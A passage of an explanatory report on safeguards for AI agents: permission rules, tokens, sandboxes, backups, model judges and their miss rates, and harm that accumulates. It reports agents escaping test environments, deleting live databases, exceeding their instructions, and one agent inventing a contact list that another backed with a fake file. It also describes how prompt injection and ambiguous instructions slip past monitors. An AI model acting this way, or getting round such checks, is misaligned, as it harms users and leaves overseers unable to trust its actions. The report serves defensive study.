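In these tests, Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user by automatically approving every loosening of the rules. The low attack rates therefore show that the model, GPT-4o, usually wrote good rules, but they are little evidence of how well the approval step works. No attacks succeeded on AgentDojo when a person reviewed the initial rules and every loosening. But Shi and colleagues assumed that this person would spot a malicious address, and most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command.

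*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantee depends on correct and complete rules, which people can easily get wrong. An office with six actions can probably write such rules by hand, but it would be much harder for a company whose agents use hundreds of tools.

### AGENTCAP issues a token for every call

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) combines rules with short-lived tokens. In its banking example, a payment token lasts 30 seconds and works once, and the agent can get it only after checking the balance. The system also refuses the token if the recipient's name appears only in a document the agent has read, and not in the user's request or another trusted source. This check resembles the data labels in FIDES, but it covers only the arguments that the rules mark as sensitive.

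The researchers tested AGENTCAP on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, which contains 1,054 attacks. The table shows results without and with the system.

| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 69.9% |
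| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 69.9% |

When nobody was attacking, the system lowered the task completion rate by 2.0 to 7.2 percentage points, with the largest drop for GPT-5.4 on AgentDojo. Each figure comes from a single run, and the attackers did not adapt their methods to the system.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also reran Progent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Progent let through about the same share of attacks as AGENTCAP, but the agent completed only 68.0% of ordinary tasks with it, compared with 78.4% with AGENTCAP. Progent's rules often allowed only the argument values that the model had predicted, so they blocked legitimate calls with other values. The comparison is not quite even, because AGENTCAP's developers wrote its rules after reading the benchmark's task descriptions, while Progent's model wrote rules during each task. An organisation that knows its agent's tasks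 in advance, as the admissions office mostly does, has the same advantage as AGENTCAP's developers.

Hand-written rules can also be too strict. AGENTCAP includes a program that checks the rules for contradictions before the agent starts. In a customer-service example, it found that the agent could never delete a customer, because one rule required the agent to hold a certain permission first and another prohibited combining that permission with deletion.

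### What a sandbox isolates

Limits on individual calls work less well for an agent that writes and runs its own code, since one command can do many different things. A sandbox restricts everything the code can reach. It usually isolates three things:

- **Files:** the agent can open only the folder it needs for the task.
- **Network:** the agent has no connection, or can reach only approved addresses.
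- **Credentials:** passwords stay outside. If the agent needs data from a protected system, a program outside the sandbox logs in and passes on the result.

File and network restrictions depend on each other. An agent with unrestricted network access can send out any file it can read, and an agent that can edit any file may be able to change its own network settings. The list of approved addresses also needs care. An agent may need a code-sharing site for programming, but if it can post there, it can make information public.

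Sandboxing can reduce the number of approval prompts, because commands that can't affect anything outside the sandbox don't need a person's permission. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing cut prompts by 84% in its internal use of Claude Code. That figure doesn't measure whether accidents became rarer. Programming also suits sandboxes unusually well, because most of the work happens in one folder. An assistant that sends letters would benefit less, since every letter has to leave the sandbox.

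Agents have sometimes got out of test environments and reached external systems, so an organisation shouldn't assume that its sandbox will contain an agent. IMDA recommends trying forbidden actions before deployment to check that the restrictions work.

### Working on a disposable copy

A sandbox can also make a destructive action reversible for a while. Suppose the office gives the assistant a copy of its database for the monthly clean-up. The assistant deletes 37 files from the copy, and the software lists the differences from the original. If the list includes an applicant who hasn't withdrawn, the officer discards the copy, leaving the original unchanged.

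The protection ends when results leave the sandbox. Deleting the same 37 files from the live database is a separate action and keeps its rating of 3. The software should delete only the files on the approved list. If it replaced the live database with the edited copy, it would erase whatever officers had entered since the assistant started.

The same approach applies to letters, which stay pending until an officer sends them. However, the copy of the database doesn't protect sensitive data, because it contains the same passports and medical certificates as the original. The network restrictions therefore matter just as much.

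### Keeping backups out of the agent's reach

If an agent has to work on live data, the organisation needs a snapshot (a copy of the data saved at one moment). TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that PocketOS's backups were on the same volume (virtual disk) as its live data, so deleting the volume removed both.

Railway also gave people who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the agent used the API, where deletions took effect immediately. According to Tom's Hardware, PocketOS eventually got its data back, and Railway now delays both kinds of deletion by 48 hours.

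Similar accidents followed. In July, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reported that an agent running Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live database for a test one, and that backups restored only part of the data. In September, *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) described an agent that deleted 48,000 files and data that could have helped reverse the change.

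Storing backups separately from the database is a good start. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* describes a continuous archive in separate storage, from which the owner can restore the data to a new database without overwriting the damaged one. But separate storage may not help if the agent has a token for the whole account. The agent's credentials should not allow it to delete backups, shorten their retention period or create a new credential that allows either.

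Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course platform DataTalks.Club, took this approach after a Claude Code agent deleted its live database. Amazon's cloud service restored the data within a day. Grigorev then added backups in more places, daily restore tests and protection against deletion. These measures also help if a person makes the mistake. He didn't change the agent, according to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*.

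### Enforcing the six permissions

Each mechanism serves a different criterion. A network block limits the audience because the agent can't send anything to a blocked address. Snapshots and disposable copies help make changes reversible. A scoped token mainly limits the data an agent can read or change, but also limits the audience if it specifies the recipient.

The admissions office could combine them like this:

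| Action | How the office enforces the permission | Main criterion served |
|---|---|---|
| Search the course catalogue | The assistant has read-only access to public pages | Data sensitivity |
| Summarise a file for one officer | A token opens one applicant's file, and the session has no e-mail or web access | Data sensitivity and audience |
| Change an applicant's status | The tool accepts only an applicant's number and copies the recorded decision | Data sensitivity |
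| E-mail a decision to an applicant | The officer's approval creates a token for one letter | Audience |
| Publish a notice on the website | The assistant can save drafts, but only officers' accounts can publish | Audience |
| Delete withdrawn applicants' files | The assistant works on a copy, and a separate program deletes the approved files after taking a snapshot | Reversibility |

The tool for status changes is the easiest of these protections to implement. It has no field for the new status, so a planted instruction can't turn a rejection into an offer. At worst, the assistant copies a correct decision at the wrong time.

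### A permitted e-mail with the wrong content

Suppose the assistant drafts a rejection for an applicant whose recorded decision is an offer, and a tired officer approves it. The token names the right applicant and the approved text, and the letter goes out once, before midnight, so the gateway doesn't block it. A sandbox wouldn't block it either, because the office has opened a route for approved letters.

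Some attacks also trigger no forbidden call. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao examined the attacks that still succeeded with GPT-4o and found that one group aimed only to change what the agent told its user. Shi and colleagues say Progent cannot prevent such attacks. An applicant's planted request for a flattering summary is one example, and someone would have to compare the summary with the file to catch it.

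## Checking actions by machine before they run

A short program could catch the mistaken rejection letter by comparing it with the decision recorded for that applicant, and it would work as well on the fortieth letter of the day as on the first. Most actions are harder to check because nobody has recorded a right answer to compare them with.

Developers have automated the decision in three main ways:

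| Method | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | The tool's name, its arguments and a list of rules | No rule covers the action, or the text of the call doesn't show the harm |
| Computed search for a way back | A description of which actions undo which, and the current state of the system | The description is wrong, or the user wanted an action that has no undo |
| Model judge | The user's request, the proposed call and a written policy | The judge misreads what the user agreed to, or its answer changes between runs |

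Any of these checks can allow a harmful action (a miss) or block a harmless one (a false alarm).

### Fixed rules on tools and arguments

A fixed rule always produces the same result for the same tool call. For example, an office might allow the e-mail tool only when a message has exactly one recipient. Rules like this run in milliseconds, and anyone can read them to find out why the software blocked an action.

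Developers can easily test whether software follows its rules, but it is harder to test whether the rules are right. Waghmare and Sufi's software passed all 738 checks of its rules for rating tool calls, but they had derived the expected answers from the same rules.

It takes many rules to cover what an agent might do. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) tested a system that checks an agent's commands, file operations and web requests before they run. In a set of 300 test cases, a simple list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 88.4% of the dangerous actions. The system's 170 rules missed 5.4% and raised false alarms on 2.3% of the safe actions.

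An attacker can also disguise a forbidden command, for instance by giving the delete command another name. AgentTrust converts nine kinds of disguise back into plain commands before it applies its rules. When Yang switched this step off, the miss rate on a second set of 630 cases rose from 6.4% to 15.7%.

AgentTrust allows an action by default if no rule matches and nothing looks risky, whereas Waghmare and Sufi's system treats an unknown call as irreversible. The stricter default suits an office with six known tools, where an unrecognised call probably means something has gone wrong. A programming agent may issue hundreds of different commands a day, and stopping at every new one would soon bring back approval fatigue.

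Rules that check only the text of a call can't catch harm that depends on something outside it. Programmers often run "make clean" to remove temporary files, but a separate file in the project defines what the command deletes. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the same command removes temporary files in one project and the source code in another.

### How POLAR searches for a way back

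Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, describe a system that blocks an action unless it can work out how to undo it. It has five steps:

1. Before the agent starts, a person describes how each tool that changes something could be undone, and gives each description a confidence *w* between 0 and 1. An exact inverse scores *w*. An action that is reversible only under some condition scores *w* if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Compensation scores *w* × (1 − loss), where the loss reflects what the undo leaves behind, such as a fee. Actions that use something up for good, or that have an effect outside the system, score 0.
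2. At each turn, the software works out the current state from the database and the calls the agent has already made.
3. When the agent proposes one or more calls, the software goes through them from last to first and looks for a way to undo each one. Together these make up a candidate undo sequence.
4. The sequence gets the score of its weakest step.
5. If the score is below 0.80, or the software can't find a complete sequence, it refuses the call.

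Suppose an agent wants to book a 300-euro flight that costs 30 euros to cancel. The person who described the tools has set the confidence that cancelling works at 0.95 and the loss, which is the fee divided by the price, at 0.10. The score is 0.95 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.855, so the software allows the booking. With a 60-euro fee, the loss would be 0.20 and the score 0.76, and the software would block the booking. If the agent also proposed to e-mail the traveller a voucher, that step would score 0 and bring the score of the whole sequence to 0.

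The single score combines doubt about whether a cancellation will work with the fee for cancelling. A free cancellation that works with a confidence of 0.80 gets the same score as a certain cancellation that costs a fifth of the price, but someone should test the first and decide whether to pay for the second. Using the weakest step's score also ignores the number of steps, so ten bookings with ten fees get the same score as one booking with one fee.

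POLAR uses no language model to make the decision, so the same call in the same state always gets the same score. But it doesn't carry out the undo sequence or simulate the result, so if the person describing the tools forgets an effect, the score will be too high. In the admissions office, someone might record that officers can reset an applicant's status but forget that the word "offer" triggers an automatic e-mail.

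### POLAR's results

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Six models each attempted 50 tasks three times in every setting, with and without POLAR. The table shows the mean task reward, a score from 0 to 1 for completing the task, first without POLAR and then with it.

| Model | Airline tasks | Retail tasks | Telecom tasks |
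|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.351 → 0.462 | 0.213 → 0.113 | 0.030 → 0.068 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.291 → 0.473 | 0.047 → 0.076 | 0.009 → 0.062 |
| Nemotron-9B | 0.277 → 0.387 | 0.168 → 0.135 | 0.133 → 0.081 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | 0.370 → 0.478 | 0.101 → 0.076 | 0.012 → 0.011 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.527 → 0.453 | 0.455 → 0.213 | 0.093 → 0.113 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.660 → 0.541 | 0.383 → 0.173 | 0.327 → 0.267 |

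With POLAR, four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on the airline tasks. The other two, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-27B, had done best on those tasks without POLAR, and both got worse with it. Five of the six models got worse on retail. Across all 18 combinations of model and setting, only eight improved.

Even the airline gains are less certain than they look, because Kang and colleagues left runs that ended in errors out of the averages. When they compared only tasks that finished both with and without POLAR, the four gains ranged from 0.067 to 0.137, and the smallest could be due to chance.

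The retail losses may have occurred because the calls POLAR blocked most often there were returns, exchanges and cancellations, which customers often request. The system gives these calls 0 because they have effects outside the shop's database, whether or not the customer wants them. The guide for describing tools also lists transferring a customer to a human agent as an irreversible external effect, although this is usually the cautious choice.

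The search for an undo sequence may not explain the improvement on the airline tasks either. Kang and colleagues also tested a version that could use only exact inverses. The airline has none, so this version refused almost every change. It raised Qwen3-8B's reward by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same tests. A weak agent that makes many wrong changes may do better simply because most of its changes are blocked.

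Task reward also doesn't measure prevented harm. An agent can lose reward because POLAR blocked a refund the customer was entitled to, or gain reward without POLAR preventing any harm. Nobody labelled POLAR's 1,745 blocked calls as harmful or harmless, so the experiment can't show how often POLAR was right to block them.

### What a model judge reads, and when

A model judge can take into account what the user asked for, which POLAR ignores and fixed rules can rarely express. The best descriptions of such judges come from companies that sell programming agents and have replaced most approval prompts with judges.

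Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that most actions never reach the judge. Read-only tools run without its approval, and so do edits to files inside the project folder, which a programmer can review later. The judge checks the rest before they run, including commands, web requests and changes outside the folder. It first makes a quick decision to allow or block, leaning towards blocking. It reasons through the case and decides again only if the first decision is to block.

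The judge reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. If it read those too, an agent could get an action allowed by claiming that the user had approved it, and a web page could contain instructions aimed at the judge. But this restriction means the judge can't always determine where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the judge can't determine whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

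Cursor, which makes a rival programming tool, lets its judge read more. According to Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, the judge can open project files to see what a script would do. This deals with part of the "make clean" problem but exposes the judge to text an attacker may have written.

Auto-review, OpenAI's judge for its Codex agent, runs only when the agent tries to act outside its sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the judge reviewed the other 720. It rejected seven, and in four of those cases the agent found a safer way to continue.

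All three companies send the reason for a rejection back to the agent so it can try something else. In Claude Code, a person takes over after three rejections in a row or 20 in a session.

An admissions office couldn't copy Anthropic's design for every check. A judge checking whether a planted instruction had made a summary more flattering would have to read the personal statement that contains the instruction.

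### How often the judges are wrong

Auto mode had a false alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff. The quick first answer alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5%. The second look removes most of those false alarms but also lets more dangerous actions through. It raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted.

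Auto mode's miss rate varies enormously between tests. The tests below used different versions, and Anthropic strengthened the judge during 2026.

| Dangerous actions in the test | Share missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| 1,053 dangerous commands, also shown to human testers | 11% |
| Attacks designed by the testing company Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |
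| Actions by agents whose instructions left the target or scope unclear | 81% |

The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. An example of this mistake would be treating a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

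The 81% comes from an independent test focused on this weakness. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents tasks with a clear goal but an uncertain target or scope. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 36.8% never reached the judge because the agent made them by editing files in the project folder. Of the actions it checked, the judge missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flagged 31.9% of the safe ones. The researchers don't regard this as contradicting Anthropic's figures, because they chose unusually ambiguous tasks. But the admissions officer's instruction to "deal with the people who withdrew this week" is ambiguous in the same way.

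The judge still missed fewer of the dangerous commands than Anthropic's human testers did, 11% compared with 86%. Anthropic nevertheless recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

OpenAI reports that its judge caught 90.3% of invented cases of overstepping and 99.3% of invented prompt injections. In Trajectory Labs' injection tests, the judge reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. Trębacz and colleagues caution that such a judge offers no firm guarantee. Cursor's judge blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, but Gomes and McPeak give no miss rate, so outsiders can't tell how many of the other 96% it should have blocked.

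### Verdicts that change between runs

A model judge may also give different answers to the same question. Cursor's developers ran their test cases repeatedly and looked for cases where the judge was inconsistent, such as allowing an action six times and blocking it four times. They found that inconsistent answers usually meant the written policy was unclear, and they tightened it.

Clearer wording may not be enough to make a model's verdicts consistent. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) measured how often models changed their verdicts when judging the same item again. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in about 0.2% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 5 to 10%. These were general judging tasks, not decisions about agents' actions. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found that rewording a policy without changing its meaning could reverse safety judges' verdicts even in clear cases. For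 three of the four models tested, this happened in about 3% of those cases. The fourth, a Gemini model, changed 6.5% of its verdicts, or 21.5% if answers that the software couldn't read count as changes.

Unstable verdicts are a bigger problem when an agent can try again. If a judge blocks a dangerous action nine times out of ten and each attempt is independent, the action has about a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) of getting through within three attempts. A limit on rejections helps, and so does reusing earlier verdicts. AgentTrust stores its judge's verdicts and reuses them for identical requests, but a slightly different request gets a new verdict.

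### Combining rules with a judge

AgentTrust can combine rules with a language model that acts as a judge. In the version Yang tested, any action the rules block stays blocked. DeepSeek-V3 reviews every other action, and the stricter of the two verdicts applies. The model assesses reversibility and data exposure, along with the effect on the system, the risk to passwords and whether the action goes beyond the task.

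| Method | Misses, 300 cases | False alarms, 300 cases | Misses, 630 cases | False alarms, 630 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 5.4% | 2.3% | 6.4% | 2.1% |
| Judge only | 2.3% | 7.5% | 1.7% | 3.2% |
| Rules and judge | 0.8% | 9.0% | 0.3% | 4.8% |

Adding the judge nearly eliminated misses but increased false alarms. Many of these concerned routine commands, such as copying files to a test server, that look risky to a model unfamiliar with the company's practices. In a small trial, Yang consulted the judge only when the rules were inconclusive. This kept about 80% of the reduction in misses, with only about 30% of the extra false alarms.

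The figures for the rules are probably too favourable. Yang labelled the 300 cases alone, added rules when the larger set revealed gaps, and then tested the improved rules on the same cases.

### Running the action first

Because reading a command's text has limits, CAPER, a system by Wu, Chen and colleagues, runs the command in a sandbox. It first saves a copy of the sandbox and disconnects the network. After the command runs, CAPER gives a model judge a short report, including which files changed, which protected files the command read and which addresses it tried to reach. If the judge allows the command, the changes stay; otherwise, CAPER restores the saved copy.

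The researchers built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command destroys a file, and paired each with a harmless task that uses the same command. When Claude Code's auto mode checked the commands, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Replacing its check with CAPER reduced this to 6.9%, with the same agent and judge model. The judge model was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, so the results may differ from those with Anthropic's own judge.

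CAPER's judge wrongly blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins without the report and 1.0% with it. Asking the model to predict the effects didn't reduce these false alarms.

The method works only for effects that stay inside the sandbox, so the admissions office could use it for deletions but not for letters. A malicious program might also detect the sandbox and do no harm until it runs outside. Wu, Chen and colleagues didn't test this possibility.

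### Why most alerts can be false

Even a fairly accurate judge can raise more false alarms than correct ones if the actions it looks for are rare. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 80 are irreversible, in line with Anthropic's estimate of 0.8%. The judge misses 10% of the irreversible actions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

- correct alerts: 80 × 0.90 = 72
- false alarms: 9,920 × 0.01 ≈ 99
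- share of alerts that are correct: 72 ÷ 171 ≈ 42%

A person who checks all 171 alerts will find that most are false, and may start to dismiss them. At the lower false alarm rate of 0.4% that Anthropic measured on its own traffic, there are about 112 alerts, and 64% are correct. At a false alarm rate of 9%, which AgentTrust's combined system had on its first test set, about 7% of alerts are correct.

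Sending fewer harmless actions to the judge also helps. If a sandbox contains all but 720 of the actions, as in OpenAI's snapshot, and all 80 irreversible ones are among those 720, a 1% false alarm rate produces about six false alarms, and 92% of the alerts are correct. This estimate is optimistic, because actions that leave a sandbox are probably harder to judge than those that stay inside.

Most irreversible actions, such as sending a correct decision letter, are ones that somebody wants. If only eight of the 10,000 actions are harmful mistakes, and the judge looks for those with the same error rates, it raises about 107 alerts, of which seven are correct. False alarms do little harm when the agent can find another route, but much more when each one interrupts an officer.

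### Which criteria a machine can check

Audience is the easiest criterion to automate because software can usually look up who will receive something. Auto mode now checks whether a code repository is public or private before the agent sends code there, so the judge doesn't have to infer it.

Data sensitivity is harder to check by machine. Pattern matching can find passwords and passport numbers, and information-flow labels can track data that someone has already classified, but neither would find a sentence in a newsletter that indirectly reveals who has been ill. A model judge might find it, if it had all the relevant facts.

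Software can check some of the conditions for reversibility. Auto mode's judge now receives a list of unsaved changes before a command that could discard them runs. POLAR can search for an undo sequence, and CAPER can restore a sandbox. None of them can rule out that someone outside has seen the result.

The admissions office could therefore use fixed rules for most of its checks. These rules can confirm that a letter has one recipient and matches the recorded decision, and that every file due for deletion belongs to someone who has withdrawn. A model judge could check notices for personal details. Officers should still approve all three actions, because these checks can't establish whether the recorded decision was right or whether a notice is accurate.

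### What a good test set would need

To get better evidence about these methods, at least two people who didn't build the system should decide which actions are harmful, without seeing its verdicts. The developers should also never see the final test cases. After Anthropic improved the judge in auto mode, for example, Apollo Research tested it on attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

Where possible, the labels should depend on what happened rather than on another model's opinion. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 69 types of task from documented incidents and known software behaviour, and wrote 32 versions of the instructions for each. A program compares the system's state before and after each run, and checks the differences against a list of what the agent should change and what it must leave alone. Across five combinations of agent and model, the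 agent went beyond the intended target or scope in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted. Hints that a mistake would affect a shared system barely made the agents more cautious.

A test set should also resemble real use. More than half of AgentTrust's 630 cases are dangerous, whereas dangerous actions are rare in practice. But a random sample of real actions would have to be very large to include enough dangerous ones. Measuring a miss rate of about 10% to within three percentage points takes roughly 384 dangerous actions. If 0.8% of actions were dangerous, someone would have to label about 48,000 to find that many. A practical test would use one set of ordinary actions to measure false alarms and another, with many dangerous actions, to measure misses.

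Harm is the hardest thing to measure. Anthropic tried to measure it in Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 2.4% of the flagged sessions that used auto mode, compared with 6.3% of those in which people approved actions by hand. These rates are more relevant than a count of blocked commands, but a model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so those who used auto mode may have given their agents different work.

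A fairer trial would randomly assign teams to an automated judge or to manual approval and count the incidents that followed, including harm from blocked or delayed actions. One admissions office is too small for that. It could run a judge for a month without letting it block anything, and have officers who haven't seen the verdicts review all the flagged actions and a sample of the rest.

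## Harm that builds up or appears late

If the admissions assistant deletes one applicant's file by mistake, the office can restore it from a backup. The harm is much greater if the assistant makes the same mistake 400 times, or if nobody notices until the backups have expired, even though each call has the same three ratings. Permission rules, model judges and approval screens mostly deal with one call at a time, as did Anthropic's study of how often agents take irreversible actions.

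### Small risks repeated many times

If every action has the same chance *p* of going wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in *n* actions is:

P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose each update the assistant makes to an applicant's status has a 0.1% chance of happening before the selection panel has confirmed the decision. The chance of at least one such error is about 10% over 100 updates, about 63% over 1,000, and more than 99% over 5,000. To keep the chance below 5% over 1,000 updates, the assistant could make no more than about one error in 20,000 updates.

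Errors often aren't independent, because an agent that misunderstands an instruction may repeat the mistake across a whole batch. Suppose the assistant handles applicants in batches of 50 and has a 0.1% chance of getting an entire batch wrong. Over 1,000 updates, the chance of any error falls to about 2%, but each error now affects 50 people. The average number of wrong updates is still one.

An agent's error rate may rise as a task gets longer. Reid and colleagues cite tests in which models summarising meetings for several parties leaked private information about 40% of the time, despite instructions to protect it. They also cite evidence that models get substantially worse at withholding information over long interactions, so a short test could underestimate the error rate of an agent that works all day.

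Some harm appears only when many small effects add up. If the assistant describes applicants from one region slightly less warmly than the rest, an officer who reads any one summary will find nothing wrong with it, but over 4,000 files some applicants may lose places. Similarly, facts that are harmless on their own can reveal something sensitive when combined.

### Errors that later steps rely on

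IMDA gives the example of an agent that invents an inventory figure, which leads later steps to order too much or too little stock. Suppose a shop has 500 chairs and its agent records 5,000. Over the next month the agent cancels deliveries and accepts large orders, and each decision is reasonable given the recorded figure. A check that compares each order with the recorded inventory will approve the order. Correcting the figure later won't bring back the cancelled deliveries.

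Adding more agents to check the work may not help much. Reid and colleagues describe a study by Barrak in which one agent planned a task, another carried it out and a third criticised the result. A flawed plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. This suggests that an organisation with limited time for review should spend it on the plan.

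Errors last longer when agents store them. The AI Village is a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and files, and each has its own memory. In mid-2025, four of the agents were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. It asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, and Claude Sonnet created an empty file named as if it were an export of the list. Other agents then took the file as proof that the list existed. The four agents searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them that there was no list. Each agent had lost more than eight hours by the time a person ended the search.

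Creating an empty file is about as reversible as an action can be, so almost any permission rule would allow it. But deleting the file would not have fixed the problem in this incident, because the agents also had the false belief in their memories. Using models from different companies didn't prevent the problem. The incident involved older models and is little evidence of how often such things happen.

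Reid and colleagues recommend recording who created each shared file and what evidence they used, and periodically checking stored facts against an outside source. In the admissions office, the assistant could look up a deadline in the official calendar each time instead of relying on a note from last week. This takes an extra call, but a wrong note then affects at most one piece of work.

### Changes that other people build on

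Undoing a change usually gets harder as other people start to rely on it. IMDA notes that a change may be hard to reverse if it triggers obligations such as a contract or a sale. Suppose the assistant wrongly changes an applicant's status from "offer" to "withdrawn":

| Time since the change | What others have done | What it takes to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | Nothing | An officer resets the status |
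| One week | The housing office has given away the applicant's room | Two offices have to correct their records and find another room |
| One month | The next person on the waiting list has accepted the place | The university must withdraw that offer or admit one student too many |

The database can restore the old status as easily after a month as after ten minutes. But restoring it now either harms someone who had nothing to do with the mistake or requires the university to add a place. The original rating of 1 was based on the assumption that nobody had acted on the change.

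The office could ask other departments not to act on a withdrawal until an officer has confirmed it. That would keep the change easy to undo, but the waiting list would move more slowly, and some people on it would accept places elsewhere.

### Errors found after the undo window closes

An action that someone can undo for 30 days is irreversible if the mistake comes to light on day 31. If an undiscovered error is equally likely to come to light on any given day, discovery times follow an exponential distribution. The share of errors found too late is then:

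P(found too late) = 2^(−W/m)

If each undiscovered error is equally likely to be found on any given day, the share found too late to undo is 2^(−*W*/*m*), where *W* is the length of the undo window and *m* is the median time to discovery. With 30 days of backups and a median of 20 days, that share is 2^(−1.5), or about 35%.

| Undo window | Median discovery time of 20 days | Median discovery time of 10 days |
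|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 78% too late | 62% too late |
| 30 days | 35% | 13% |
| 60 days | 13% | 2% |
| 90 days | 4% | 0.2% |

Finding errors twice as fast has the same effect as keeping backups twice as long. Replit keeps seven days of history by default, which would be too short for most errors in either column.

These figures are probably optimistic for an office. People notice some mistakes within minutes and others only when they need a record. For a withdrawn applicant's file, that might be a year later, when the applicant reapplies. Two offices with the same median discovery time can therefore have very different numbers of late discoveries.

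Audits also have to happen often enough to catch errors while they can still be undone. Dayos audits a sample of its automatically resolved helpdesk tickets every two weeks. If each resolution could be undone for only seven days, and the audit were the only way to find errors, checking every ticket would catch half of the errors in time. Checking one ticket in ten would catch only 5%.

### Harm spread across many organisations

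Organisations that use similar models may all make the same mistake. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Kim and others of more than 350 language models. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had guessed at random among three wrong options, for example, they would have agreed only a third of the time.

If one university's AI assistant misreads a foreign diploma and the applicant is rejected as a result, the applicant can normally apply to another. But if twenty universities use models that misread the diploma in the same way, the applicant may get no offers. Each university sees one ordinary rejection and may have rated the action correctly.

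Agents that set prices can harm customers without making any mistake. Reid and colleagues report that after German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, profit margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors. The algorithms were not language models and could not communicate with each other. The harm comes from how competitors respond to one another. A single price change seems harmless when judged by reversibility and data sensitivity, because a station can undo it within minutes and the price contains no private data.

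Agents can also exhaust a resource they share. In GovSim, a set of simulations about fishing, pasture and pollution, language models with neutral instructions usually did this quickly, although a sustainable strategy was available. The same could happen on a smaller scale in an office where several agents share a daily allowance of calls to a paid service. Even if each call were reasonable, the agents could use up the allowance by noon and be unable to work until the next day.

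The loss of skill that Mitchell and colleagues describe can also build up unnoticed. If officers stop reading applicants' files, after a few years the office may have nobody who can tell a good summary from a bad one. Switching the assistant off would then be technically easy but very disruptive. Regular practice without the assistant would help, but it would use up some of the time the office had hoped to save.

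### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit (2025), in *Position*, a paper written with several co-authors, applies this kind of reasoning to whole societies. The argument is that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any sudden takeover by AI. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because people steer them, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy.
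2. They also serve people because they depend on them. A state needs taxpayers and officials, and a company needs workers and customers.
3. As AI systems replace human labour and judgement, institutions depend less on people and have less reason to serve them.
4. The effects reinforce each other. Economic power influences politics and culture, for example, and cultural change then affects economic and political choices.
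5. The loss of influence could eventually become impossible to reverse.

Harm can build up even if nobody makes a harmful decision at any step. A company that automates one more task may be acting sensibly and legally, and it could hire people again next year. No permission rule for individual actions would stop this gradual harm.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes the problem worse. In response, people who expect to lose work or influence may organise, governments may restrict a technology, and countries may take different paths. Jedlička argues that by leaving out conflict and collective action, Kulveit's account treats technology as if it determined social change by itself. One historical comparison is that an invention opens a door, but people decide whether to go through it.

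The objection is strong against any claim that societies will drift into disempowerment without resisting, but weaker against the claim that they could resist and fail. Strikes work because employers need workers, and Kulveit expects that kind of influence to disappear. Much therefore depends on whether people resist while they still have it. Jedlička argues that the expectation of advanced AI could itself cause serious social disruption.

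Another objection is that if AI systems reliably do what their owners want, at least some people will stay in control and can use AI advisers to spot the danger. The reply is that companies and states will own most of these systems and may have different interests from the people they are supposed to serve. This disagreement is about institutions as much as AI, and experiments with today's agents can't settle it.

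### The value of waiting

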